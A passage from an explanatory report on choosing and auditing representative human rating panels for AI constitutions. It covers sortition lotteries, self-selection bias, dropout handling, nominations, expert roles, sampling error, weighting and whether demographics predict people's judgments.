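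LEXIMIN also allows the final draw to be held in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted its probabilities into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, then drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. Each volunteer could check her own chance by looking up how many of the panels included her. A laboratory suspected of hand-picking its raters could do the same.

### What quotas cannot repair

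LEXIMIN is fair to the people in the pool, but it has no information about those who never joined. Suppose that 60% of graduates approve the statement "the AI should refuse to give medical advice", whether or not they volunteered. Among non-graduates, 50% approve, but 70% of those who volunteered do. The true figure for the country is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 50% = 53.5%.

A panel with exactly 35 graduates and 65 non-graduates will on average give

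0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 70% = 66.5%.

The panel's figure is 13 points too high, although it meets every quota. If the laboratory adds a statement to its constitution when 60% of the panel approve, this statement will usually pass when it should fail. A larger panel drawn from the same kind of volunteers would have the same error. The quotas make the error worse in this case, since a simple lottery would give 64%, which is 10.5 points too high. The quotas move seats from graduates to non-graduates, and only the graduate volunteers are typical of their group. This example supports the doubt expressed by a commentator in *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, who wrote that quotas "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative pool.

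A quota on something closely related to the answer can help. Perhaps non-graduates who use chatbots approve the statement 80% of the time and those who don't approve it 40% of the time. If a quarter of all non-graduates use chatbots but three quarters of the non-graduate volunteers do, that explains the whole gap between 50% approval among all non-graduates and 70% among the volunteers. The laboratory could then reserve about 49 of the 65 non-graduate seats for people who don't use chatbots. Only 40 of its 160 non-graduate volunteers would qualify, so it would have to recruit more before it could fill the panel. It would also need a reliable survey of how many people in the country use chatbots. Such figures may be hard to find for attitudes such as distrust of technology companies. The first questionnaire of a deliberative poll is one way to find out which attitudes matter.

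### Correcting for who volunteers

Much the same researchers had earlier proposed to equalise chances among everyone in the population, not just among volunteers. This is the idea of *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). If organisers send r letters at random and a person with traits x accepts with probability q(x), they can give everyone the same overall chance by setting each volunteer's selection probability to

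π(x) = k / (r × q(x)).

People from groups that seldom volunteer then have a better chance in the final draw. Suppose that the laboratory's 400 volunteers had come from 10,000 random invitations instead of an open call. About 3,500 letters would have gone to graduates, of whom 240, or 6.9%, accepted. About 6,500 would have gone to non-graduates, of whom 160, or 2.5%, accepted. The formula gives graduates a 14.6% chance in the final draw and non-graduates a 40.6% chance, the same chances as the quotas gave. Everyone who received a letter would therefore have had a 1% chance of a seat. This is a good answer to volunteers who complain about unequal chances in the final draw, since those chances offset unequal acceptance rates.

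With many traits, the method requires stronger assumptions. Organisers don't know the traits of people who ignored the letter, so they have to estimate q by comparing the volunteers with outside data on the population. Their estimate is right only if willingness to take part depends on the traits they recorded. They also need to send enough letters that even the most reluctant kind of person turns up in the pool. If only 0.5% of some group accepts, the formula requires a selection probability of 200%, and the laboratory would have to send at least twice as many letters. The method also guarantees the quotas only approximately. A group's number of seats can miss its target by about as many people as there are recorded traits, which is a small error on a panel of 1,000 but a large one on a panel of 40. Flanigan and colleagues later wrote that the assumptions are incompatible with current practice,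 and they designed LEXIMIN to take the organisers' quotas as given.

The correction also leaves the 13-point error exactly as it was, because in this example it draws the same panel.

### Using more of the possible panels

LEXIMIN has another weakness. In the pool of six, it gave Ana and Carl a joint chance of one third and never put Ana with Dora, although that pair meets the quotas too. In a real pool, it settles on a small set of panels, and details of the software can determine which people serve together. Paul Gölz, one of its inventors, returned to the problem five years later. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose to make the draw as unpredictable as the quotas allow. They maximise its entropy,

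H = −(the sum over all feasible panels P of λ(P) × log λ(P)),

which is greatest when every feasible panel is equally likely. It amounts to holding a simple lottery again and again until a panel happens to meet the quotas. That would take far too long, so their program, MAXENTROPY, counts the feasible panels in an efficient way and gets the same result.

In the pool of six, each of the five feasible pairs now has a 20% chance. Emma and Finn each appear in only one pair, so their chances fall to 20%, while the other four each have 40%. A variant called FAIRMAXENTROPY finds the most random lottery that gives each person the chance LEXIMIN calculated. That lottery gives Emma and Finn's pair a chance of 1/3 and each of the other four pairs 1/6. Everyone again has a chance of 1/3, and Ana is as likely to serve with Dora as with Carl.

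De Azevedo and Gölz tested the methods on 86 real pools of volunteers. They first scored panels on how many different combinations of traits they included, with higher scores being better. MAXENTROPY scored 0.914 and LEXIMIN 0.823, but FAIRMAXENTROPY, which gives each volunteer the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN does, scored 0.910. LEXIMIN's panels therefore seem to be less varied because it draws from a small set of panels, not because it aims to treat volunteers equally.

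They then removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked how often the panels still had the right balance on it. In many cases LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting the missing quota, while MAXENTROPY had some. This result is more relevant to a rating panel, since a laboratory can't set a quota for every trait that affects the ratings. But it covers only traits that organisers had recorded. It also concerns only the variety of panels that a given pool allows, so if the pool has no cautious non-graduates, no panel drawn from it will have any.

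MAXENTROPY gives the volunteers least likely to be chosen a smaller chance than LEXIMIN does. Across the 47 pools where all the methods could be compared, the median for the lowest selection probability was 0.8% with MAXENTROPY, 5.2% with LEXIMIN and 0.1% with LEGACY. The fair variant, FAIRMAXENTROPY, would avoid this loss, but it is slow. Within the time limits of the tests, MAXENTROPY could draw a panel from 78 of the 86 pools, while FAIRMAXENTROPY using LEXIMIN's selection probabilities could do so for only 48.

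### False answers

Volunteers report their own traits, and unequal chances of selection give them a reason to lie. Suppose that 20 of the laboratory's 240 graduates claim to have no degree. The pool now seems to have 180 non-graduates for 65 seats. Each liar's chance of selection rises from 14.6% to 36.1%, while each honest non-graduate's falls from 40.6% to 36.1%. About seven of the 65 non-graduate seats will go to graduates, but the laboratory's records will show that it met its quotas.

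Earlier theoretical work, summarised by de Azevedo and Gölz, found LEXIMIN especially easy to exploit. It raises the lowest chances of selection first and does little to limit the highest, so people who claim a rare combination of useful traits can bring their chances close to 100% as the pool grows. One alternative limits this gain but can leave many volunteers with no chance of selection. Under similar assumptions, de Azevedo and Gölz prove that MAXENTROPY limits the gain about as well as any method can, without excluding anyone who could serve on a feasible panel.

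On the real pools, the highest selection probability averaged 97.5% under LEXIMIN and 90.9% under MAXENTROPY. Under both, the median was 100% after rounding, because some groups had so few volunteers that filling the quotas took nearly all of them. These figures show how much a volunteer could gain by lying about their traits, but they don't measure how many volunteers lie. Organisers can check a date of birth or an address much more easily than a political opinion, so the attitude quotas that would do most to correct self-selection are also the easiest to cheat. A laboratory can make cheating harder by not publishing its quotas and by asking about traits before explaining how it will use the answers.

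### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panel members won't come. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Many of these groups are also hard to recruit, so dropouts can undo much of what the quotas achieved.

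Organisers often keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Suppose the laboratory picks 20 alternates in the same proportions as the panel, seven graduates and 13 non-graduates. If four graduates and 16 non-graduates then drop out, the panel will be three non-graduates short. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of leaving from past assemblies, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On data from real assemblies, this kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual rules of thumb did, with fewer alternates, even though the estimates were probably poor in places. The method was much less sensitive to bad estimates when it measured how far each quota was missed instead of just whether all of them were met.

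The method assumes that people drop out independently, but a snowstorm or a lost email can keep many away at once. It also always picks the best alternates for the purpose, so some volunteers are certain to be chosen and others have no chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) addresses both problems by choosing a panel that can lose members and still be about the right size and mix. The organisers set a minimum and a maximum selection probability, for example 5% and 50%, and say how far off they think the estimated dropout rates could be. The algorithm then chooses a panel to withstand the worst pattern of dropouts within that margin.

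In tests on real pools, preparing for far too much dropout generally did more damage to the quotas than preparing for too little. Making volunteers' chances of selection more equal also moved the final panel further from its quotas, roughly in proportion. Organisers who insist on nearly equal chances therefore have to accept a less representative panel after people leave. A laboratory whose raters work alone online can often avoid this trade-off by drawing replacements from the pool as people leave, but that is much harder for a panel that has to learn and deliberate together.

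## Combining public panels, experts and nominated members

Because a statement like the one about medical advice involves both facts and values, some developers and researchers divide the rating work, or the panel seats, between different kinds of people.

### The public sets the aims and experts write the rules

Someone who votes for "the AI should refuse to give medical advice" may want to protect patients and expect a refusal to do that. Her vote combines a wish with a prediction, and the prediction may be wrong, since a patient who gets no answer might guess the dose. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, propose asking the public only about outcomes and values, and leaving experts to work out which behaviour would achieve them. In simplified form, the public's support for an answer a is then approximately

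the sum over all aims j of w(j) × Δp(j | a),

where w(j) is how strongly the public supports aim j, and Δp(j | a) is how much the answer changes the probability of achieving it. The public supplies w and the experts supply Δp. In an ordinary vote on answers or rules, each voter has to supply both.

Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of request about mental health: general information, non-urgent problems and emergencies. For each kind, about 300 Americans discussed online what a chatbot should achieve, avoid and respect. They wrote more than 1,000 statements. Only about ten people voted on each one, and software predicted the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest agreement into draft aims, seven mental health experts edited them, and about 300 people voted on the edited aims. An aim was kept if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66%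 did in the least supportive demographic group.

Between 96% and 98% of participants supported the final sets of aims, as did at least 92% of every group the researchers compared. An earlier process, in which the public developed a policy on how a model should behave, had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that many disagreements disappeared once people no longer had to predict what a policy would do. That is plausible, but the aims are also vaguer than a policy. People who disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone about to leave a marriage could still agree on the aim "The user avoids impulsive actions".

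The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, with quotas for age, gender and political party. Of these participants, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans in a Pew survey, and only 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the US population. These imbalances probably matter little to the final vote, because every group, including those defined by ethnicity and by excitement about AI, gave at least 92% support. Correcting the share of any one group could not bring the total below that. The imbalances could matter more in the first discussion, where people who worry about AI might have proposed aims that nobody else thought of.

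The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request, with help from GPT-4. For example, one rule forbids the chatbot to promise that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom, to keep users from forming a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim. A rule's weight is the share who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the aims. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

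Another language model, GPT-4o, graded how well an answer followed each relevant rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The answer's score is

[the sum over the rules of weight × grade] / [the sum of the weights].

If an answer follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To check these scores, mental health experts directly rated how well 65 answers served the aims. The correlation between their average ratings and the automatic scores was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. The automatic scores also correctly ranked an answer the experts thought served the aims above one they thought worked against them about 96% of the time. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.833.

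This is a promising result from a small sample. It shows that the scores reproduce expert opinion, but it does not show that users fare better. The averages could also hide disagreements like those among the three psychiatrists who rated 360 answers, and Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the scores. Although the participants ranked the aims, the rules are weighted as if all aims were equally important. So if reassuring a user conflicts with giving an accurate picture of an illness, the balance depends on the experts' rules instead of the public's ranking. A laboratory could correct this by weighting each aim by its rank.

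The experts' part of the work can be slow. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), seven experts spent about a year preparing datasets that turn abstract principles into training examples. The paper does not test Konya's method.

The division of labour suits subjects where people largely agree on what they want and experts know how to achieve it. It would help less with the statement about alerting the police. Almost everyone could support both privacy and safety as aims, and the disagreement would begin when the experts had to write a rule that sacrificed one of them.

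### Nominated candidates and a lottery

If a laboratory has no list of suitable people to invite, or may be suspected of choosing raters who agree with it, it can ask organisations or peers to nominate candidates and then draw the panel from the nominees by lot.

Suppose the laboratory asks ten organisations for six names each. Eight are medical associations, and all 48 of their nominees think the AI should refuse to give medical advice. The other two are patient groups, whose 12 nominees disagree. If the laboratory picked a panel of 12 by hand, it could seat any number of supporters from none to 12. A lottery gives each of the 60 nominees a 20% chance, so the average number of supporters is

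12 × 48/60 = 9.6.

Supporters would have a majority in about 99 draws out of 100, and every seat in about one draw out of 20. If the public is evenly divided, a random panel of 12 adults would have six supporters on average.

The lottery stops the laboratory from choosing the members, but the bias in the nominations carries over to the panel. The laboratory still has some influence because it chooses who may nominate. If it had replaced two of the medical associations with patient groups, the average would have fallen to 7.2. Each nominator also has to name several people for every seat, because with only one name per seat the lottery would make no difference.

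American federal courts once found many of their jurors through nominations. In northern Alabama, according to the *Jackson v. Morrow Brief for Appellees*, the court used veterans' posts and other organisations to find "key persons", who then recommended possible jurors. *Jackson v. L Morrow* explains that the names of qualified people went into a box or wheel, from which the court drew the list for a trial. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Rabinowitz v. United States* (1966), Black people made up 38.5% of adults in the Macon Division in Georgia but only about 7.4% of the names on its 1953 jury list. A random draw of 12 from that list would have included 0.9 Black jurors on average, compared with 4.6 if the list had matched the adult population, and would have included none about 40% of the time.

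A biased list doesn't always produce a lopsided panel. A partial dissent in *Rabinowitz v. United States* noted that the grand jury in the case had five Black members. *Rabinowitz* nevertheless ended the key-man system, in which jurors were recommended, according to *United States v. Tillman*, and the federal court in Atlanta switched to voter registration lists. For systems that still relied on recommendations, the Southern District of Indiana's *United States v. Duke* (1967) set a useful test, requiring that the people making them know, as a group, a cross-section of the community. The challenge in *Jackson v. L Morrow* failed because nobody had proved whose names were in the box from which jurors were drawn. A laboratory that wants outsiders to be able to check its draw should therefore publish the make-up of its pool and the names of its nominators.

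The Global Assembly of 2021, a citizens' assembly on the climate, drew lots among nominees on a much larger scale. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers first chose 100 points on the globe by lottery, with densely populated places more likely to be drawn. They recruited a community organisation near each point, and these organisations nominated 675 people in all. A second lottery picked 100 members, one for each point, to match the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

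According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), the hosts found candidates by knocking on doors at random and approaching people in the street. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation whose lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, found that some hosts had nominated friends, colleagues or relatives of people they knew. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate. The hosts' reasons for breaking them included lockdowns, street crime and the danger of approaching strangers about politics in authoritarian countries. Someone in the pool had about a one in seven chance of a seat, but where hosts nominated through their contacts, a person unknown to the host had almost no chance. The evaluators mainly interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so their report doesn't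 show how common such nominations were.

The final panel closely matched its demographic targets and nearly matched its target for opinion, with 32% of members not thinking climate change was a global crisis, compared with 33% of the world's population. Yet neither climate denial nor deep criticism of capitalism featured in the discussions. People can doubt that there is a crisis without denying climate change, and some members may have kept quiet. Hosts also had to nominate two doubters for every four people who saw an emergency, and some struggled to find any and may have settled for mild ones. Curato and colleagues suggest that the experts' framing of the subject also narrowed the debate.

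The organisers of a later Global Assemblies event, on food and climate, again relied on local hosts to help recruit its 105 members. This method is reasonable where there is no register of residents, and it also suits expert panels, since there is no complete list of experts. But even a fair draw can miss the people with most at stake. The 2021 location lottery selected no locations in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change affects most.

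### Reserved seats and separate groups

A laboratory can reserve seats for the people the model affects most, or consult them separately. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind consulted such groups separately. They recruited 44 Americans through an outside firm: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and nine Latino people. They chose these groups partly for their history of marginalisation and partly because they were feasible to recruit. Within each group they sought a mix of ages, incomes and places of residence, but didn't draw participants at random. Each participant received $150.

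The groups met in eight online sessions of 90 minutes. Beforehand, participants rated six to nine conversations between a user and a chatbot for appropriateness. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships, and the chatbot treats him as no longer underprivileged because he has worked in industry for five years. Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage him from applying. Two researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and experts on each community checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

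Bergman and colleagues compared the result with the rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set of rules that fell into five of their ten categories. A rule that fitted two categories counts towards both.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
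| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Participants in all four groups wanted accurate answers with sources. Other rules came from a single group. Latino participants, for instance, didn't want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour.

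The low figure for avoiding harm may partly reflect which conversations participants saw. To spare them, the researchers left out very toxic conversations and picked ambiguous ones, which gave people less reason to ask for rules against threats or abuse. The study also had no comparison group from the general public, so the interest in impartiality may not be specific to these communities. It does not show that the community's rules make a model less harmful, which Bergman and colleagues leave to future work.

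STELA is good for discovering problems that most users would never notice. It can't show how many people share a view, because nine Latino participants are too few to give a reliable percentage and they weren't a random sample.

Reserved seats on a larger panel raise a different problem. Suppose that people who take several medicines for a chronic illness make up 5% of adults, and the laboratory gives them 30 of its 100 seats. Of these patients, 20% want the AI to refuse medical advice, compared with 60% of everyone else. The figure for the country is

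0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 60% = 58%,

but the panel will on average give

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 60% = 48%.

A statement with majority support in the country would lose on the panel. The laboratory can restore the right proportions by weighting each patient's vote by 5/30 (about 0.17) and each remaining vote by 95/70 (about 1.36). The weighted total is then about as precise as that of an ordinary panel of 77. But the laboratory hears from 30 patients instead of about five, enough for a rough idea of how patients differ from one another.

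Weighting corrects the vote count, but 30 patients may still persuade more people during discussion than five would. It also removes any extra power the reserved seats were meant to give. The laboratory can protect a group without giving it more votes by requiring a minimum level of support within that group, as Konya and colleagues did with their 66% threshold. This effectively gives the group a veto, which isn't neutral either, because when a statement fails, the model keeps whatever behaviour the laboratory had already given it.

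Reserved seats make the most sense when the model's mistakes heavily affect a group that is easy to identify and too small to be heard otherwise. The laboratory should explain why it chose that group and publish the group's ratings separately.

### Which questions the experts answer

Experts can influence a public panel without sitting on it. A deliberative poll has time for experts to answer only a few of the participants' questions. Suppose 20 members of a panel of 100 want to know what happens to people who can't afford a doctor if chatbots refuse to advise them. If the moderator picks five questions about wrong doses instead, the experts can answer them all honestly and the panel will still hear only about the risks of chatbot advice.

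*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for this based on justified representation, an idea from voting theory. If n participants can ask k questions in total, any n/k of them who want to know much the same thing should get a question. With 100 participants and five questions, n/k is 20. For each question that participants proposed, the audit finds the largest group who would all clearly prefer it to anything on the chosen list. It then takes the largest of these groups and divides its size by n/k. The list fails if the result is 1 or more.

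The researchers audited 12 sessions of past deliberative polls, including four from Meta's forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. The moderators' choices of questions failed the audit in six. In the worst case, from the 2023 forum on chatbots, the experts were asked 11 of the 293 proposed questions, so about 27 people with a shared interest should have been enough to get a question. Instead, about 60 people, or 2.23 times that number, would have preferred the same unasked question. Choosing questions at random would have done better in that session, with an average ratio of 1.27.

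A program that searched the participants' own questions for the best list passed the test in every session, with results between 0.24 and 0.53. GPT-4o was less reliable when asked to write questions that summarised everyone's. Its average result failed the test in three sessions and was worse than the moderator's in two, one of them only marginally. The best of 100 lists it wrote passed in every session. Stanford's online platform now includes the audit, so a moderator can check a list before the experts see it.

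The audit relies on a guess about which questions participants preferred, because the researchers didn't ask them. Software compared the wording of the questions, on the assumption that people value a question more the closer it is to their own. The audit leaves out anyone who proposed no question and counts only one concern for anyone who had two.

A representative list of questions also doesn't guarantee balanced answers. In the Global Assembly, a committee of experts chose the question for debate, wrote the information booklet and picked the speakers. Curato and colleagues report that the committee favoured action possible within five years over ideas such as "degrowth", which may be why members hardly discussed them. Konya's experts also edited the public's aims, but the public then voted on the edited version. That vote could reveal that an aim had been distorted, but not that one was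 missing. To address omissions, Bergman and colleagues asked each community's first group what was missing from the conversation themes experts had suggested, and added the answers to the material for its second group.

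## Checking whether the ratings represent the population

Suppose the laboratory has collected its 100 panel members' ratings of the 200 statements, and an auditor wants to know how closely the results match what all adults in the country would say. The available checks range in difficulty from those that need little more than a count of the raters to those that determine whether the raters had settled opinions.

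### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random panel differs from the population by chance. If n people drawn at random from a large population rate a statement, and a share p of them approve it, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n].

If 50% of a randomly selected panel of 100 people approve of a statement, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so approval in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. About 95 out of 100 panels selected this way come within the margin of the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

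The margin of error applies to one statement at a time. Across 200 statements, about ten results will differ from the population's actual approval rate by more than the margin, and nobody can tell which ones. If the laboratory requires 60% approval to add a statement to its constitution, it should treat a result of 63% as inconclusive.

The auditor should count the people who rated each statement, because the total number of ratings can mislead. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are, but they came from 100 people who each rated the same 150 requests, so the sample size for a claim about the public is 100. In many datasets, each text is rated by only a few of the raters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that the raters of a whole dataset may match the population even though the few who rated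 any one text do not. If five people rate each statement, the margin of error is 44 percentage points.

All these margins assume a random draw from the population. For a panel of volunteers, they measure only how much the result would vary if the laboratory drew another panel from the same kind of volunteers.

### Small minorities

A group that makes up 8% of the population gets eight seats on a proportional panel of 100. If four of the eight approve a statement, the margin of error is about 35 points, so approval in the group could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If all eight approve, the formula for the margin wrongly gives zero. An exact calculation puts the group's approval between 63% and 100%.

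The panel's overall result doesn't reveal the minority's view either. If the whole minority switched from opposition to approval, overall approval would rise by only 8 points, which is less than its margin of error. A panel can therefore give a fair estimate for the country but almost no information about the minority. Smaller groups may be missing altogether, since a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

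Large datasets have the same problem. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used online comments rated by 5,002 Americans, of whom only 23 were non-binary. When the researchers repeated their tests on different parts of the data, the scores for predicting non-binary raters' answers typically varied by 6 to 7.5 points, compared with about half a point for men.

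### Weights and effective sample size

An auditor can correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting each person's ratings by 1 divided by their probability of selection. If organisers draw home addresses at random and invite one adult from each, an adult who lives alone is twice as likely to be invited as one who lives with another adult, so the second person's ratings should count twice as much.

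Under the laboratory's quotas, graduates in the pool had a 14.6% chance of selection and non-graduates 40.6%. Weighting the panel by the inverse of these chances would undo the quotas and bring graduates back up to 60% of the total, as in the pool. To weight the panel correctly, the auditor needs each person's chance of getting from the population onto the panel. Nobody knows that chance after an open call, so the laboratory has to weight the raters to match census figures instead, as YouGov did for Meta's forum.

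Unequal weights make a result less precise, because a few people's answers then count for a lot. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a rule of thumb for the loss, called the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision as a weighted panel. The laboratory could skip the final lottery, have all 400 volunteers rate the statements, and weight their ratings. The weights would be the same as in the earlier education example, about 0.58 for each of the 240 graduates and 1.63 for each of the 160 non-graduates. The weights add up to 400 and their squares add up to about 504, so the effective sample size is 400²/504, or about 317. The margin of error would be 5.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the panel of 100.

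If the raters work alone online, the laboratory would therefore do better to keep everyone, provided it can pay for four times as many ratings. A panel that meets for a weekend has to be smaller. The larger group would narrow the margin of error, but neither choice removes self-selection, so the 13-point error in the earlier example would remain.

Weighting makes the estimate much less precise when the pool is very unbalanced. If only 10 of the 400 volunteers were non-graduates, each would need a weight of 26, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 23 equally weighted raters. One unusual non-graduate could then change the result by several points.

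The same calculation shows how reweighting a minority differs from oversampling it, which the laboratory did by reserving extra seats for patients. The table compares three panels of 200 people for a group that makes up 8% of the country, with margins of error calculated at 50% approval.

| Panel of 200 | Members from the group | Margin for the group | Effective sample size | Margin for the country |
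|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16 | 24.5 points | 200 | 6.9 points |
| Half the group's proper share, reweighted | 8 | 34.6 points | 192 | 7.1 points |
| Oversampled, then weighted back | 100 | 9.8 points | 117 | 9.0 points |

Reweighting restores the group's share of the total but adds no information about the group, since the same eight people count double. Oversampling gives a useful estimate for the group but makes the national figure moderately less precise. It is better when the laboratory wants to know what the minority thinks, while reweighting is enough to correct a slightly unbalanced total.

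### Whether demographic traits stand in for values

Quotas and weights correct the ratings only if the recorded traits are related to how people judge. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on American ratings of whether online comments were toxic. They trained a language model with a separate output for each rater, then added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, using one trait at a time. The added layer did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, and grouping raters at random worked just as well as grouping them by trait.

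The model already had about 20 ratings from each person, and these may have contained the information that a trait could have added. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning also explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

A trait that hardly predicts an individual's answer can still affect a panel's average. Suppose that 60% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates approve a statement. Education then explains less than 1% of the variation in answers, but if graduates make up 60% of the panel and only 35% of the population, the panel will overestimate approval by 2.5 points. Quotas can remove that error, so they are still useful when a trait predicts answers weakly, although they can then correct only small errors.

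Combinations of traits may predict ratings better. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same collection of toxicity ratings and reached the opposite conclusion from Orlikowski and colleagues. They gave a model eight traits at once, including education, politics, race and income. It scored 0.645 at predicting individual ratings, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.543 for a model that learned each rater's habits without any traits. They attribute the earlier result to the study's design, in which the model had to learn a separate output for each person from very few ratings.

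However, they split the data into training and test sets by comment rather than by rater, and their figures imply that about two thirds of the raters in the test set were also in the training set. A description covering all eight traits may fit only one or two people, so the model could have used it partly to identify individual raters. Predicting the ratings of people who were not in the training data would be a better test of the assumption behind quotas.

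Maurer and colleagues analyzed a set of hate-speech ratings with a statistical model that accounts for each rater's general strictness. They found no effect of any single trait, but they did find an effect of age combined with politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and the reverse was true among liberals. Setting a separate quota for each trait wouldn't account for this, because it doesn't control the number of older conservatives.

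The researchers also came close to directly testing demographic matching. They randomly split 4,309 raters from several countries, who had rated the same comments, into two halves with similar traits and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the cut-off in one half, because halving the data makes small effects harder to detect. Even so, two panels with similar traits can show different patterns of judgment. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was an attitude, the importance a rater gave to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

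Demographic traits seem to explain little of the variation in judgments about AI. Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, such as empathy and moral values. Together these explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, and 6.9% when the analysis included combinations. Much of the remaining variation was between the requests, which ranged from harmless to dangerous, so no trait of the raters could have explained it. With 24 predictors and only 100 people, some of the apparent effect of combinations may come from the quirks of a few individuals.

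How much ratings differ between demographic groups also depends on the subject. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model whose parts could specialise in different demographic groups. It did best on ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and doctors' conversations with patients, where raters disagreed a lot. It had no advantage on ratings of safety, where demographic traits predicted little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose the preferable action in each of many everyday scenarios, and choices were similar across all the recorded demographic groups.

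In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight sets of safety ratings. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity accounted for an average of about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, and the cultural zone of a rater's country, a grouping based on an international survey of values, accounted for about as much. In six of the eight datasets, the zone still helped to predict ratings after controlling for demographics. This is a reason to doubt panels like the one Sana and colleagues drew, which met American quotas with raters from several countries.

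Saakyan and colleagues also divided the world into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items qualified. A laboratory that left out that group would have labelled these items safe. The 10% figure counts every item for which such a split was more likely than not, sometimes estimated from three raters per group. With a threshold of 70% probability, it falls to about 3%.

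Quotas are worth keeping as protection against a badly unbalanced panel, but an auditor shouldn't accept them as evidence that the raters' values match the population's. An auditor can learn more by asking the raters a few questions from a good national survey, for instance on trust in technology companies, and comparing their answers with the survey results. Such a comparison showed that participants in the *Chain of Alignment* experiment were unusually enthusiastic about AI, even though the panel had met its quotas.

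### Unstable answers

All these checks assume that each rating reflects an opinion the rater holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people who invent an opinion when asked often give a different one months later. Other people form a judgment on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

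Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in two datasets used in research on training AI. In one, a rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, *PluriHarms*, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Extreme cases like these prove little by themselves, but across three pairs of requests that one of the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the paired requests.

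They then examined what would happen if a developer removed the inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms*. According to their summary, this changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the detailed results, however, the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged requests more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the whole group's average by only about half as much.

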